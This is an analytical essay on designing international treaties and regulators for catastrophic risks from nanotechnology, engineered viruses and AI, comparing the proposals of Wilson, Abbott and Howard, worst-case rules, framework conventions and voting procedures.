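His procedure begins with a level of risk that society is willing to accept. His proposed international regulator, a body of experts, examines the available data on a technology and decides whether there are reasonable grounds for concern that its risk exceeds that level. If so, specific duties take effect in every state party. These could range from safety requirements to a prohibition until scientists have studied the risk further. Developers who want to continue must then rebut the experts' finding.

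Wilson's example is a swarm of tiny robots that would search for oil underground, an idea researchers were already pursuing. If experts found the risks uncertain but saw reasonable grounds for concern, states would have to restrict or ban the swarms, even without evidence that one had ever harmed anyone. Companies would then have to answer the concern before using them.

The procedure would have some advantages over the collider suits. One body would decide for all parties, so a project could not escape review just because the country where someone sued did not control it. The experts would not have to wait for an injured plaintiff, and they would have the scientific training that judges lacked.

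But Wilson does not say how much evidence makes a concern reasonable or what a developer must prove to rebut it. A company might only have to show that the experts had misread the data, as in an ordinary appeal. If it instead had to prove that its product was safe, the project could be stopped indefinitely, because nobody can prove that a new machine will never cause a disaster.

The German Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) offers a way to fill the first gap. A warning could count as reasonable if it describes a possible chain of events, fits established science or explains why it departs from it, and addresses the known evidence against it. By that standard, warnings about the Large Hadron Collider would probably not have met Wilson's trigger. As the judges read the documents, even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models.

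### Guarding against the worst case

The trigger requires experts to judge whether a risk exceeds an acceptable level, which they cannot do without any idea how likely the disaster is. Wilson thought that no amount of research would reveal the probability of some disasters.

Estimates of the collider's risk differed greatly. Wilson cites Martin Rees's figure of one chance in 50 million of a global catastrophe, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's range of one in a million to one in 10,000. If a disaster would have killed all seven billion people then alive, Rees's figure implies an average of 140 deaths and Ord's highest figure implies 700,000. The physics might justify an average of 140 deaths, but plainly not 700,000.

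Suppose that states are considering a worldwide limit on making a class of very deadly viruses. The limit would cost $1 billion a year in inspections and lost research, and would remove the risk of an escape, which would kill 10 million people. If a regulator values each life at $1 million, an escape would cost $10 trillion. All of these numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of an escape each year | Average loss avoided each year | Compared with the $1 billion cost |
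|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Ten times the cost |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Equal to the cost |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | One hundredth of the cost |

The limit is well worth its cost in the first row and not worth it in the last. If informed scientists disagree across that whole range, the regulator cannot use the calculation to decide what to do. The size of the worst case matters as much. If an escape could kill all eight billion people now alive, the limit would be worth its cost at a chance of one in eight million a year, even without counting future generations.

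Wilson's fallback does not depend on estimates of likelihood. He takes the point about unknowable probabilities from Richard Posner and the rule itself from Sunstein, two legal scholars who had written about the economics of catastrophe. The body of experts would identify an "extremely bad worst case scenario" and the steps that would prevent it, however unlikely it was. States would have to take those steps if the cost was modest and did not divert money from other crucial investments. In the invented case, the limit would probably meet this test, because $1 billion a year is about 12 cents for each person in the world.

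The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because governments could nearly always have spent the same money on something crucial, such as vaccines or clean water. Read strictly, the rule would therefore require almost nothing, and Wilson does not say how strictly he means it.

Wilson also suggests another fallback, which has no limit on cost. States could ban or restrict a technology until scientists prove that they can keep the harm below the catastrophic level. For example, states could forbid laboratories to synthesise certain highly fatal viruses until experts show that a vaccine would prevent deaths on a global scale. This kind of proof is more reasonable than the kind the trigger seems to require, because a developer can test whether a vaccine works but cannot measure the chance of an escape that has never happened. However, scientists might have to make the virus to test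 the vaccine, and the H5N1 researchers had defended their work in much the same way. An exemption for vaccine research would solve this problem, but it would also allow the work that most worried Wilson.

### Objections to acting on the worst case

One objection is that a regulator could list any technology. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) rejected a duty to disprove every warning for this reason. It thought nuclear physicists disagree so constantly that such a duty would make experiments impossible. Wilson's trigger partly avoids the problem by requiring a concern to be reasonable. His fallback is much more open to the objection because it applies regardless of the available information. Even if each precaution had a low price, the total could be high, since a thousand precautions at $1 billion a year each would cost $1 trillion a year.

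Wilson could reply that experts, rather than frightened members of the public, would draw up the list. That would remove many fanciful warnings, but experts would also need a test for what to include. The best fix would be to apply the German condition to the fallback, so that a worst case counted only if someone could explain coherently how it might happen. States would then miss a danger whose discoverers had not yet worked out their theory, but they could refuse a demand to stop a harmless experiment, which Wilson's wording makes difficult.

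Forbidding useful work is also dangerous, as Hughes had warned. Suppose that, in the invented case, the limit on viruses delays a vaccine that would have saved 1,000 lives a year. At $1 million a life, the delay raises the total cost of the limit to $2 billion a year, so the limit is worth having only if the yearly chance of an escape is above one in 5,000, twice the earlier threshold. If the experts counted only the deaths from an escape, they would approve the limit too readily.

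Defenders of precaution can answer that the two kinds of loss are unequal. A society can recover from the deaths caused by a late vaccine, but humanity cannot recover from extinction. This is a good argument for giving extinction extra weight, but not for ignoring the other deaths. Wilson's fallback includes a cost limit that could take account of those deaths. His main trigger has no such limit, and he does not say whether the experts must consider what people lose when a project stops. A drafter who used the trigger should add that duty.

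Another objection is that the worst-case rule covers only the easy cases. Registering laboratories or training their staff costs little, and few people would oppose either. The difficult decisions concern technologies that are valuable because they are powerful, and giving up one of those is never a modest sacrifice. Wilson's own example is a compulsory failsafe for any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. This would be inexpensive if engineers knew how to build one. If they did not, the rule would effectively ban the system, and the sacrifice would no longer be modest.

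If a cost counted as modest whenever it was small compared with the possible loss, the rule would justify every precaution against every extinction scenario, because almost any cost is small compared with human extinction. Choosing between scenarios would then require asking how likely each one is, which the rule was meant to avoid. It is better to treat the rule as a minimum. States could agree on cheap protections without first settling an argument about probabilities, but they would still need the trigger, and some evidence, for anything expensive.

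### Abbott's alternative of gathering information first

Abbott drew a different conclusion from the same lack of knowledge. He divided the uncertainty about a new technology into three kinds. Technical uncertainty is about what the technology will become and what benefits and harms it will bring. Normative uncertainty arises when people cannot reconcile a technology with their values, or are unsure which values apply. His examples include drugs or devices that improve thinking and treatments that greatly extend life. Political uncertainty arises when officials cannot tell which rules will work, who will oppose them, or how the public will react.

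Wilson's trigger deals mainly with the first kind. Scientists can estimate how easily a virus spreads, but their expertise does not cover how much risk a society should accept or whether people ought to alter their descendants. Wilson partly recognised this, since he wanted public representatives among the experts, but he still assumed that one body could set a single acceptable level of risk for every country. Abbott thought that when a technology mainly threatens traditions or ethical principles that differ between cultures, pressure for uniform rules would do harm, and governments should only exchange information and views.

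Political uncertainty is a more practical problem for Wilson's proposed treaty. Abbott argued that few officials will willingly impose a serious restriction before they know how much it will hurt them politically. Governments joining Wilson's treaty would have to promise to obey findings about technologies that did not yet exist, without knowing which of their industries those findings would hurt.

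Abbott therefore wanted states to first produce and share information, using common terms and measurements so that countries could understand one another's results. Regulators, companies, researchers and members of the public would discuss those results. Once states knew enough to agree on detailed rules, they would adopt them as protocols to a framework convention. In the meantime, he wanted early warnings and procedures for responding quickly as problems appeared.

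Abbott's plan suits technologies whose harms build up gradually. If nanoparticles in sunscreen damaged people's health over ten years, shared test results could reveal the harm in time for governments to change the rules. The plan suits a single sudden catastrophe much less well, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. It also has no equivalent of Wilson's fallback, so it gives no instructions for a danger whose probability stays unknown after everyone has shared what they know.

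The two approaches are more compatible than their authors' conclusions suggest. Reporting duties impose little burden, so Wilson's worst-case rule would justify them immediately for any technology with a coherent route to disaster, and the reports could supply the evidence required for his trigger. The provisional exception in the World Trade Organization agreement already works somewhat like this, because a country that restricts imports without enough evidence must seek more.

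Collecting information about a possible hazard can itself be dangerous. To find out whether H5N1 bird flu could become contagious between mammals, researchers made a strain that spread between them.

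## Choosing between a prohibition, a framework convention and a comprehensive treaty

The early proposals differed more on what kind of agreement states should sign than on the dangers. They varied in how much states should promise before anyone could demonstrate a hazard, and in how many technologies one agreement should cover.

### Bans on a technology or on its use in weapons

Howard attached two draft treaties to his 2002 article and said they were meant only to stimulate debate and criticism. The milder one, Version A, adapts the 1967 Outer Space Treaty almost line by line, replacing "outer space" with "inner space", his term for the world of atoms and molecules.

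Version A allows civilian nanotechnology. All states may explore and engineer inner space for peaceful purposes, but none may develop, test or deploy a nanotechnological weapon. Governments must authorise and supervise private laboratories, let other parties visit facilities, and pay for damage that their nanotechnology causes to other parties.

The Outer Space Treaty is an encouraging model in one respect, because states agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit before any of them had done so. They also worked in stages. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles in 1963, and the treaty followed four years later. Howard's preamble leaves blanks for the number and date of a similar declaration on nanotechnology, so even he seems to have expected states to start with soft law.

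Some of the borrowed provisions don't fit their new subject. The 1967 treaty bars states from claiming territory in space. Howard's version bars them from appropriating inner space, which means little when inner space exists inside every object in every country. The 1967 treaty also requires a state to consult others before an experiment that could interfere with other states' space activities. Howard's version requires consultation before an experiment that might disrupt another country's nanotechnology, but not before one that might poison its people. A separate clause tells states to avoid "harmful contamination", but only through "appropriate measures", the kind of vague duty that Wilson later criticised in the biodiversity treaties.

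The scope of the weapons ban is unclear. Gsponer pointed out that weapons laboratories had spent decades making tiny mechanical parts for nuclear warheads, including locks and detonators that make accidental explosions less likely. Version A forbids "atomically-engineered objects" that carry nuclear weapons, which could be read broadly to cover these safety devices. Neither of Howard's drafts contains a definition that would settle the question, and the nuclear powers would be very unlikely to sign without one.

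Gsponer wanted any treaty to cover all reasonable long-term applications. For over thirty years, he wrote, arms controllers had assumed that nobody would build a missile defence system because it would never work well enough, and then they faced a determined attempt to build one. This is a good reason to include weapons even when experts doubt that they will work. But each weapon added gives some government another reason to refuse the treaty.

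Version B would ban nanotechnology altogether. States would promise never to engage in, support or encourage "nanotechnological exploration and engineering" for any purpose. A new Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would supervise the ban and could refer offenders to the UN Security Council. The preamble calls nanotechnology "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", a phrase the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used against the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

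The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, told its readers that this draft would outlaw all nanoscale research and, if anyone could enforce it, bring scientific and technological progress essentially to a halt. The first claim is fair, since the draft covers exploration as well as engineering and makes no exception for medicine or defence. Read strictly, it could even cover ordinary chemistry, which also rearranges molecules.

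The institute also called the draft "plan B", which suggests a fallback, but Howard saw it as a rival. He thought that states should regulate a technology if the danger is what other people might do with it and abolish it if the danger is the technology itself, and that no treaty could combine the two approaches. He expected regulation to win because governments and companies had already invested so much. The hydrogen bomb supports that prediction, since a few months after Fermi and Rabi objected to it, President Truman ordered work on it to continue.

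Annas, Andrews and Isasi proposed a much narrower ban. Their draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would oblige states to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo or reproductive cell deliberately altered in a heritable way. The ban would apply to one identifiable act and would not restrict most genetic research. It would have covered the work of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. No treaty binding China prohibited this, and a Chinese court jailed him for practising medicine illegally.

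In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to begin work on a convention against cloning human beings. Almost every government opposed the birth of cloned babies, but the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, and the countries that allowed such research refused. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. A ban on cloning babies alone might have succeeded if some of its supporters had not tried to widen it.

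Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, argued against prohibiting nanotechnology in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003). He compared a ban, restriction to the military, and modest regulation alongside open civilian research. He thought a ban would be hard to enforce and would sacrifice the medical and environmental benefits, while lawbreakers continued the work in secret. He thought military control would shield the work from public scrutiny and still produce weapons. He preferred modest regulation and cited genetic engineering, where scientists had drawn up safety guidelines in the 1970s and the industry had developed without a disaster.

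Reynolds's argument is strong against Version B but much weaker against the Annas proposal, because a ban on starting certain pregnancies sacrifices little and a baby is harder to hide than a laboratory experiment. His example of genetic engineering is also less reassuring now, because the H5N1 experiments were done under the system of guidelines and professional restraint that he admired. A prohibition is most defensible when drafters can describe the dangerous act precisely and few people need to perform it. Most of nanotechnology and AI does not meet both conditions.

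### Starting with a framework

Abbott and colleagues designed their nanotechnology convention for a field that regulators knew very little about. They thought any response had to be flexible, because the technology would change quickly, and innovative, because regulators lacked the data to set ordinary exposure or emission limits. It also had to be international, to avoid trade disputes like those over genetically modified foods, and official, because voluntary forums could neither reassure the public nor act quickly in an emergency.

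They thought a framework convention might be the best way to meet all four. Such a convention leaves most specific duties for later, but it may include quite detailed duties to do research, report to other parties and share information.

The parties then meet regularly, usually as a conference of the parties, to review what they have learned. If they agree that a danger needs specific rules, they negotiate a protocol, which each state must ratify separately. A state may belong to the convention without joining every protocol. The parties can also add technical annexes or agreed declarations, or amend an earlier protocol.

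The standard example of a framework convention is the ozone treaty. In March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention, which contained so few specific duties that even governments that still doubted the need to act could accept it. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Because the institutions and procedures already existed, states could move quickly, and in September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible.

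Abbott and colleagues also drew lessons from the 1992 climate convention. They acknowledged that it had not been a great success in substance, but it had created a lasting forum, national inventories of emissions and a channel for scientific advice. They thought the official status of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was particularly important, because sceptical governments such as the United States and Saudi Arabia took part in its work and so found its reports harder to dismiss.

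The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, signed in 1947 as a temporary measure, grew over decades of negotiation into a large body of trade rules. It also showed a disadvantage of letting states choose their obligations. Members joined some side agreements and not others, and the resulting patchwork was one reason they replaced the system with the World Trade Organization. A similar patchwork would be more dangerous in rules on contagious viruses, because a pandemic could start in a laboratory in a state that had declined the relevant protocol.

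They concluded from the example of ICANN, the private organisation that manages internet addresses, that a purely private body lacks the legitimacy to regulate a technology. They expected an intergovernmental institution to replace ICANN, perhaps soon, but it remained a private non-profit after the US government gave up its supervisory contract in 2016. Their lesson may still hold for rules about public safety, but the example no longer proves it.

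Abbott and colleagues proposed a nanotechnology convention with a scientific committee to report on known and unknown risks, national reports on regulation, and task forces on subjects such as food and workplace safety. Companies would take part in a common programme for handling products safely, and governments would negotiate its minimum requirements. The group argued that the convention would be easier to agree on than climate policy, because nobody had to close an old industry or accept blame for past pollution.

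### Three replies

The *Environmental Law Reporter* reprinted a shorter version of the article with responses in August 2008. In one of them, *Regulation, Governance, and Nanotechnology* (2008), Bergeson argued that a loose international framework already existed. A working party at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, was running six projects, including a research database and safety tests on a representative set of nanomaterials. The International Organization for Standardization had groups on terminology, measurement and safety. She described these efforts as flexible, innovative and international, though not official in the way a treaty is.

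She feared that treaty talks would take money and attention away from this work and bring "divisive rancor", perhaps enough to threaten the commercial future of nanotechnology. She had a professional interest in that future, as a lawyer who advised companies on approval for nanoscale chemicals. Her point about duplication still holds. A framework convention mostly produces research, reports and common terms, and if other bodies already produce these, a new treaty adds little except official status.

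That answer works for products such as sunscreen and paint. The OECD projects that Bergeson describes dealt with manufactured materials and their effects on health and the environment, not with weapons, so they could not replace a treaty aimed at the dangers that worried Howard.

Rejeski, in *Comment on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (2008), thought the obstacle was competition between countries. More than 25 had national nanotechnology programmes, and many treated the field as a matter of prestige. Representatives of 25 countries and the European Union began talks on responsible development in 2004 and had met three more times by March 2008, but they had not agreed on any binding code. Abbott and colleagues had said that nanotechnology would be easier than climate change because it had no entrenched past, but Rejeski showed that governments could be as protective of an industry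 they hoped to have as of one they already had.

He suggested ways around the obstacle. The European Union and the United States could make an agreement and then extend it through the OECD. Companies might demand common rules if different countries, states and cities adopted conflicting ones. A series of accidents could force governments to act. Reformers could also treat nanotechnology as a lost opportunity and turn to synthetic biology, the design of new organisms. Most research in that field took place in Europe and the United States, and its possible military uses were more obvious.

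The last suggestion was perceptive, since a few years later the H5N1 experiments attracted more official attention than nanotechnology did. Hoping that accidents will prompt action does not help against an existential risk. It could work for a global catastrophe that humanity survives, but the treaty would come only after people had died.

The third reply, *Comment on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (2008), disputed the framework approach itself. In it, Blackwelder, president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, called for an immediate moratorium on putting nanoparticles into consumer products, above all food, packaging and farm chemicals, until governments had rules in place. More than 600 products already contained nanoparticles, usually without a label. He thought a treaty might take too long and noted that the climate frameworks, unlike the Montreal Protocol, had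 not worked.

The framework form can't explain why one treaty in this comparison succeeded and the other failed, because the Montreal Protocol was itself a protocol to a framework convention. But Blackwelder also pointed out that without labels, nobody can tell who has eaten nanoparticles, so researchers cannot link an illness to them or find an unexposed group for comparison. If he is right, a convention that waits for evidence may never get it. Abbott and colleagues included reporting by companies, but a drafter should also require labelling from the start.

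### One treaty for all three technologies

Wilson wanted a single treaty that could also cover technologies nobody had yet invented, without leaving the main duties to later protocols.

His first argument is that the technologies are converging, which other writers had also noticed. Howard wrote that nanotechnology was merging with genetic engineering and robotics, and Rejeski expected it to combine with biotechnology into systems whose risks would be harder to assess. If a company used AI to design a virus-sized machine built partly from living material, and each technology had its own treaty, the three treaty bodies could each decide that another body was responsible for regulating the machine.

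Wilson also argued that states cannot foresee every dangerous technology, so a treaty that lists only known dangers would miss later ones, and states would need years to negotiate another. A general treaty with a standing procedure could cover a new technology when it appeared. Finally, he was concerned that dangerous research could move to wherever the rules were weakest, since scientists can do this kind of work in many countries.

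The argument about a refuge supports wide membership more than it supports a single treaty. Combining the technologies could even reduce membership. A government that would accept laboratory inspections but not limits on its AI companies would have to refuse a combined treaty, though it could join one on viruses alone. The United States stayed out of the biodiversity convention even though it had little reason to object to some of the provisions.

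The other two arguments are better, but they concern how many technologies a treaty should cover rather than how strict it should be from the outset. In 2011 Abbott proposed equally wide coverage but kept the framework method. His Framework Agreement on Scientific and Technological Innovation and Regulation (FASTIR) would have covered innovation in general, so that states would not have to start a new negotiation for every invention. States would exchange information across all fields, so a state could refuse a protocol on AI and still report on its virus laboratories.

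FASTIR therefore addresses the problems of convergence and unknown technologies about as well as Wilson's treaty does, with less political difficulty. It handles the refuge problem less well, because a state can stay out of the protocol that matters. Wilson's treaty handles that problem better only if reluctant states join, and they have more reason to stay out of it than out of FASTIR. An agreement as broad as FASTIR could also become nobody's priority. A health ministry has a reason to attend a meeting on viruses but may not send anyone senior to a meeting on innovation.

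Wilson also rejected amending existing treaties, because he thought none of them fitted the new technologies. General AI had no obvious treaty to amend, but the option deserved more consideration for biological weapons and nanoscale poisons. Wallach's amendment needed only a few words, and most of the world's states had already joined the two weapons conventions.

Amending a treaty can be as hard as making one. The failed talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention were an attempt to add to an existing treaty, and changing the form of the document would not have removed American objections. An amendment also usually binds only the states that accept it. The main advantage of amending a treaty is that drafters can use its existing membership, meeting schedule and definitions.

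### What happened to the framework conventions

Abbott and colleagues could examine the record of the climate and tobacco conventions only up to 2008. The much longer record now available shows how long it can take to move from a framework to a protocol.

| Convention | Adopted | First protocol | Protocol took effect | Years from convention to protocol in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (Vienna) | 1985 | Montreal, 1987 | 1989 | 4 |
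| Climate | 1992 | Kyoto, 1997 | 2005 | 13 |
| Tobacco | 2003 | Illicit trade, 2012 | 2018 | 15 |

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The 2015 Paris Agreement brought in nearly every country by letting each set its own target. Annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by more than half between 1990 and 2024. The scientific panel worked much as its admirers hoped, and its warnings became steadily firmer.

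The framework method is based on the theory that states will accept stronger duties as they learn more. They did so with ozone, where only a few companies made the chemicals and those companies could develop substitutes. Climate change is evidence against the theory. Governments learned a great deal about it and still resisted stronger duties, because cutting emissions was expensive for powerful industries. Better information seems to lead to strong rules mainly when compliance is fairly cheap.

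The World Health Organization's advisers had planned the tobacco convention as a framework that would leave specific duties for later, but the negotiators put many of them into the first text, including health warnings and advertising bans. Many countries still joined, despite fears that such duties would keep them out. Abbott and colleagues counted 137 parties after about three years, and the convention now has more than 180, though the United States has still not joined.

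One warning about framework conventions was that states might join without carrying out their duties, and later evidence from the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is mixed. A 2019 *BMJ* study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues compared cigarette consumption before and after 2003, when the convention was adopted, and found that the convention had not measurably sped up the worldwide decline. Consumption had fallen faster than expected in rich countries but had risen above expected levels in poorer ones. Many governments have adopted health warnings and smoking bans, but the treaty's contribution is hard to separate from trends already under way.

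Tobacco is also an unusual subject. The tobacco convention could include specific duties from the start because doctors had spent half a century proving the harm, and nobody at the negotiations could seriously deny it. The climate convention is closer to the position of an emerging technology, and its first text contained no binding emissions cuts.

If states had signed a framework convention in 2011, when Fouchier announced his results with an engineered virus, they would still have had to agree on binding limits for experiments that make viruses more contagious. Those limits would have taken effect in 2024 if states had taken as long as they did for climate, or in 2015 if they had taken as long as they did for ozone. Wilson's experts could have acted within months if the countries with the relevant laboratories had joined.

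Delay also makes strict rules harder to adopt, a problem Abbott and colleagues underestimated. They thought nanotechnology would be easy to regulate because it was new and few industries depended on it. But their method postpones strict rules until evidence arrives, and by then companies will have invested and workers will depend on the jobs. Rejeski similarly wrote that oversight becomes harder the longer governments put off discussing it.

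A framework convention is the best of the three forms for a hazard that nobody has yet demonstrated, mainly because states might sign it. A comprehensive treaty would protect people better if everyone joined, but it would require governments to accept restrictions on industries they cannot yet identify. A general ban would require them to give up benefits they can already see. The framework should follow the tobacco convention rather than the emptier climate convention, and include the easier duties at once: registering high-risk laboratories, reporting accidents, labelling products and publishing safety tests. It could also contain a few narrow bans, like the one Annas, Andrews and Isasi proposed, where drafters can name the act and little depends on it.

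A technology treaty should have a faster procedure than usual for adding rules, and the Montreal Protocol is a useful model. Once a chemical is on the protocol's list, the parties can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the change binds every party without new ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that states must ratify. A technology treaty could divide decisions in the same way, so that states would consent once to the control of a type of experiment and could not then delay each stricter safety rule. This would be slower than Wilson's plan, but states would know in advance which activities they had agreed to have controlled.

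### Where to negotiate it

*How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013) reviews the international bodies that might produce such a treaty. Seth Baum co-founded Wilson's institute, GCRI. The table gives the paper's main considerations.

| Body | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | The most common source of global treaties | Only states and certain UN bodies can put a subject on the agenda |
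| UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) | Broad remit; more than 3,500 non-governmental organisations can take part | Only states can propose treaty text; much less weight in treaty-making |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Already works on genetic engineering and nanotechnology | Only one treaty to its name; AI lies outside its remit; tight budget |
| UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency | Has a commission on the ethics of science and technology | Prefers soft law; its treaties mostly cover uncontentious subjects |
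| OECD | Scientific and economic influence; existing work on nanotechnology and synthetic biology | Only 34 member countries at the time |
| UN Environment Programme (UNEP) | Experience with the ozone and hazardous waste treaties | Engineered viruses and AI seem to fall outside its remit |
| A new body | Could bring in several organisations and outside experts | An existing organisation or a conference would first have to create it |

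Baum and Wilson thought a new body was perhaps the best option. It would begin by studying the benefits, risks and ethics of emerging technologies, and might later draft a treaty. This approach is much closer to Abbott's method than to the treaty in Wilson's own article, which was meant to impose binding duties without waiting for years of shared research.

Wilson and Baum's models for a new body are not very encouraging. One is the UN Forum on Forests, which they said aims to create a legal framework for forests, but its members agreed in 2007 on an expressly non-binding instrument. Another is the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which drafted the convention on trade in endangered species. States adopted that convention in Washington in 1973, not at the 1972 Stockholm conference as Wilson and Baum say. The conference only called for a treaty. The convention is still a good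 example of specialists preparing a draft that governments then took up.

In May 2025 WHO's members adopted its second treaty, on pandemics, after more than three years of negotiation, but no country could sign it until they had agreed on an annex about sharing dangerous microbes. This makes WHO a more plausible place for rules on engineered viruses than it looked in 2013, though no better for AI. The treaty also fits Rejeski's prediction about accidents, since governments began negotiating it only after COVID-19 had killed millions.

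Wilson and Baum did not consider the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which negotiates arms-control treaties. Howard had noticed that its agenda, drawn up after a 1978 UN session, already included new types of weapons of mass destruction, but he called it an impractical place to begin because it was deadlocked. The conference works by consensus, so one government can block it.

The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote when consensus fails. Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, so its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority in April 2013, a few weeks after Wilson and Baum published their review. Russia and China abstained. A vote can get a text past a few opponents, but it cannot make the major powers join, and a treaty on dangerous technologies depends on them more than most treaties do.

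Wilson and Baum expected "treaty fatigue" in any forum. Some developing countries lack the officials to administer more agreements, and some rich countries distrust international law or don't want to spend more on it. This is another reason to build on existing bodies where their remits fit. A poor country that already has a delegation at WHO may be able to send someone to one more meeting there, even if it lacks the staff to take part in a new organisation.

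## Designing the international regulator and its court

Wilson proposed that a body of experts run the treaty and decide when a technology gave reasonable grounds for concern. He also proposed a court, public forums, a professional code for scientists and a review of dangerous publications. He outlined all this in about six manuscript pages and left many of the details to whoever drafted the treaty.

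### The body of experts

Wilson wanted the body to have "general regulatory authority" over dangerous emerging technologies in every state party, and suggested the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as a model. The experts could set technical limits on products, require permits, write laboratory safety rules and ban a technology outright. They could order industries to report on their work, and make developers assess a project's effects on the environment, health and society before starting it. They could also punish violators who had caused no harm, which is sensible because a laboratory can handle a deadly virus carelessly for years before anyone falls ill.

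The comparison with the EPA is partly misleading because the EPA's rules, made under statutes passed by Congress, bind companies directly, and Wilson doesn't make clear whether his experts' rules would. Where he describes the duties that a finding would trigger, states impose the restrictions, but his list of powers suggests that the experts would regulate companies themselves. If each state must first pass a law, a ban could take years to reach every country.

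The members would be scientists, lawyers, government officials, representatives of civil society (such as campaign groups and charities) and other experts, spread fairly across the world's regions. Wilson wanted the civil society members to tell the others how much risk the public would accept. But he also required special qualifications in at least one of the three technologies. If that rule applied to every member, it could exclude most of the people able to speak for the public.

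Wilson is inconsistent about whether scientists should oversee their own field. He criticised CERN for letting scientists judge their own project, yet a footnote says that people "intimately involved" in nanotechnology would be best at overseeing it. Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in small fields, where the people who understand an experiment best often work with the scientists running it or compete with them. A treaty should at least bar experts from ruling on projects in which they or their rivals have a stake. It should also say who appoints the experts, how long they serve and how many must agree to a ban, none of which Wilson specifies.

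### Changing the treaty and overriding the experts

States would keep control of the treaty itself. If the experts wanted to add a new technology or change the existing provisions, they would draft a resolution, which would bind every party once enough of them agreed. States could also vote to override an expert decision. Wilson left open whether these votes would require a simple majority or two-thirds of all parties.

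He based the procedure for changing the treaty on the Montreal Protocol. The table shows how many votes each rule would require if all 193 members of the United Nations joined.

| Decision | Rule | Votes needed if 193 states vote | Votes needed if 150 states vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Wilson's treaty or override the experts | Simple majority of all parties | 97 | 97 |
| Change Wilson's treaty or override the experts | Two-thirds of all parties | 129 | 129 |
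| Tighten a limit under the Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds of those voting, with a majority in each of two groups | 129 | 100 |

A two-thirds threshold for changing the treaty protects governments, because at most 64 states could be bound by a change they had opposed, compared with 96 under a simple majority. The same threshold for overriding the experts would leave governments less protected from the experts' decisions. A ban would remain in force even if 128 of the 193 states voted to cancel it. Absent states would in effect be voting for the experts, so if only 150 took part, 86 percent of them would have to agree. A drafter should require two-thirds to change the treaty but only a simple majority of those voting to override the experts.

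Wilson describes the Montreal Protocol's rule as a two-thirds majority of parties present and voting, but leaves out several conditions. Under UNEP's *Article 2*, the version now in force, the parties must base their decisions on scientific assessments and receive proposals six months before the meeting. They must try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. The two-thirds majority must then include separate majorities of developing countries and of the other parties. A decision normally takes effect six months after parties receive notice of it.

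Because a proposal needs a majority in each group, it can fail despite broad support. If 110 developing countries and 40 others vote, and all the developing countries and 20 of the others say yes, the proposal has 130 of the 150 votes but fails because the second group is evenly split. The original 1987 wording instead required the states voting yes to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few large users could block a decision.

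Wilson's rule contains neither safeguard. If 30 countries had all the laboratories capable of making a dangerous virus, the other 163 could impose rules on them without any of their votes. The treaty most needs those 30 countries, and this could deter them from signing. Giving them a veto would be worse, because the countries creating the risk could then block every rule. Requiring a majority among them, as the current protocol does with its two groups, is a reasonable compromise.

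The Montreal procedure is also narrower than the one Wilson wanted, which would bring in whole new technologies by vote. It applies to chemicals already on the list, while new chemicals still need ratification. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the adjustments to listed chemicals that the parties adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992 bound all of them.

### Whether states would grant such powers

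Abbott's objection that no global agency resembles the EPA applies to most of the powers on Wilson's list. He also thought governments had strong reasons to regulate too little, because they compete for new industries and some of the harm from a lax rule may fall on other countries. He compared this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

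But the same competition gives governments a reason to want a common regulator. A country that wants to restrict research on contagious viruses but fears losing its scientists to a neighbour should prefer a rule that binds both. Wilson gives the example of Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to clone a human and threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

The best evidence against Abbott is the International Seabed Authority, an international body that controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters and already has permit powers over private companies. Under the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, anyone who wants to explore there must submit a plan, with an assessment of its possible environmental effects. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission examines the plan and makes a recommendation to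 the Authority's 36-state Council. An approved plan becomes a 15-year contract. The Authority also writes environmental rules and monitors whether contractors follow their plans.

Its voting rules resemble Wilson's override. If the commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's groups of states. However, this rule protects the applicant's permission to explore, while Wilson's would protect a ban. States have accepted a strong presumption in favour of experts here, but that presumption helps industry.

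States could also agree to this regulator more easily because the deep seabed belongs to no country and commercial mining there had not begun. Still, industrialised countries objected to the original rules, and the 1994 agreement made them more market-oriented. The agreement could not take effect until at least seven states with early stakes in seabed mining had joined, five of them developed countries. The United States has never joined. Virus laboratories, by contrast, are inside countries' own territory, so accepting an international ban on their work would mean giving up more control than accepting rules for the seabed did.

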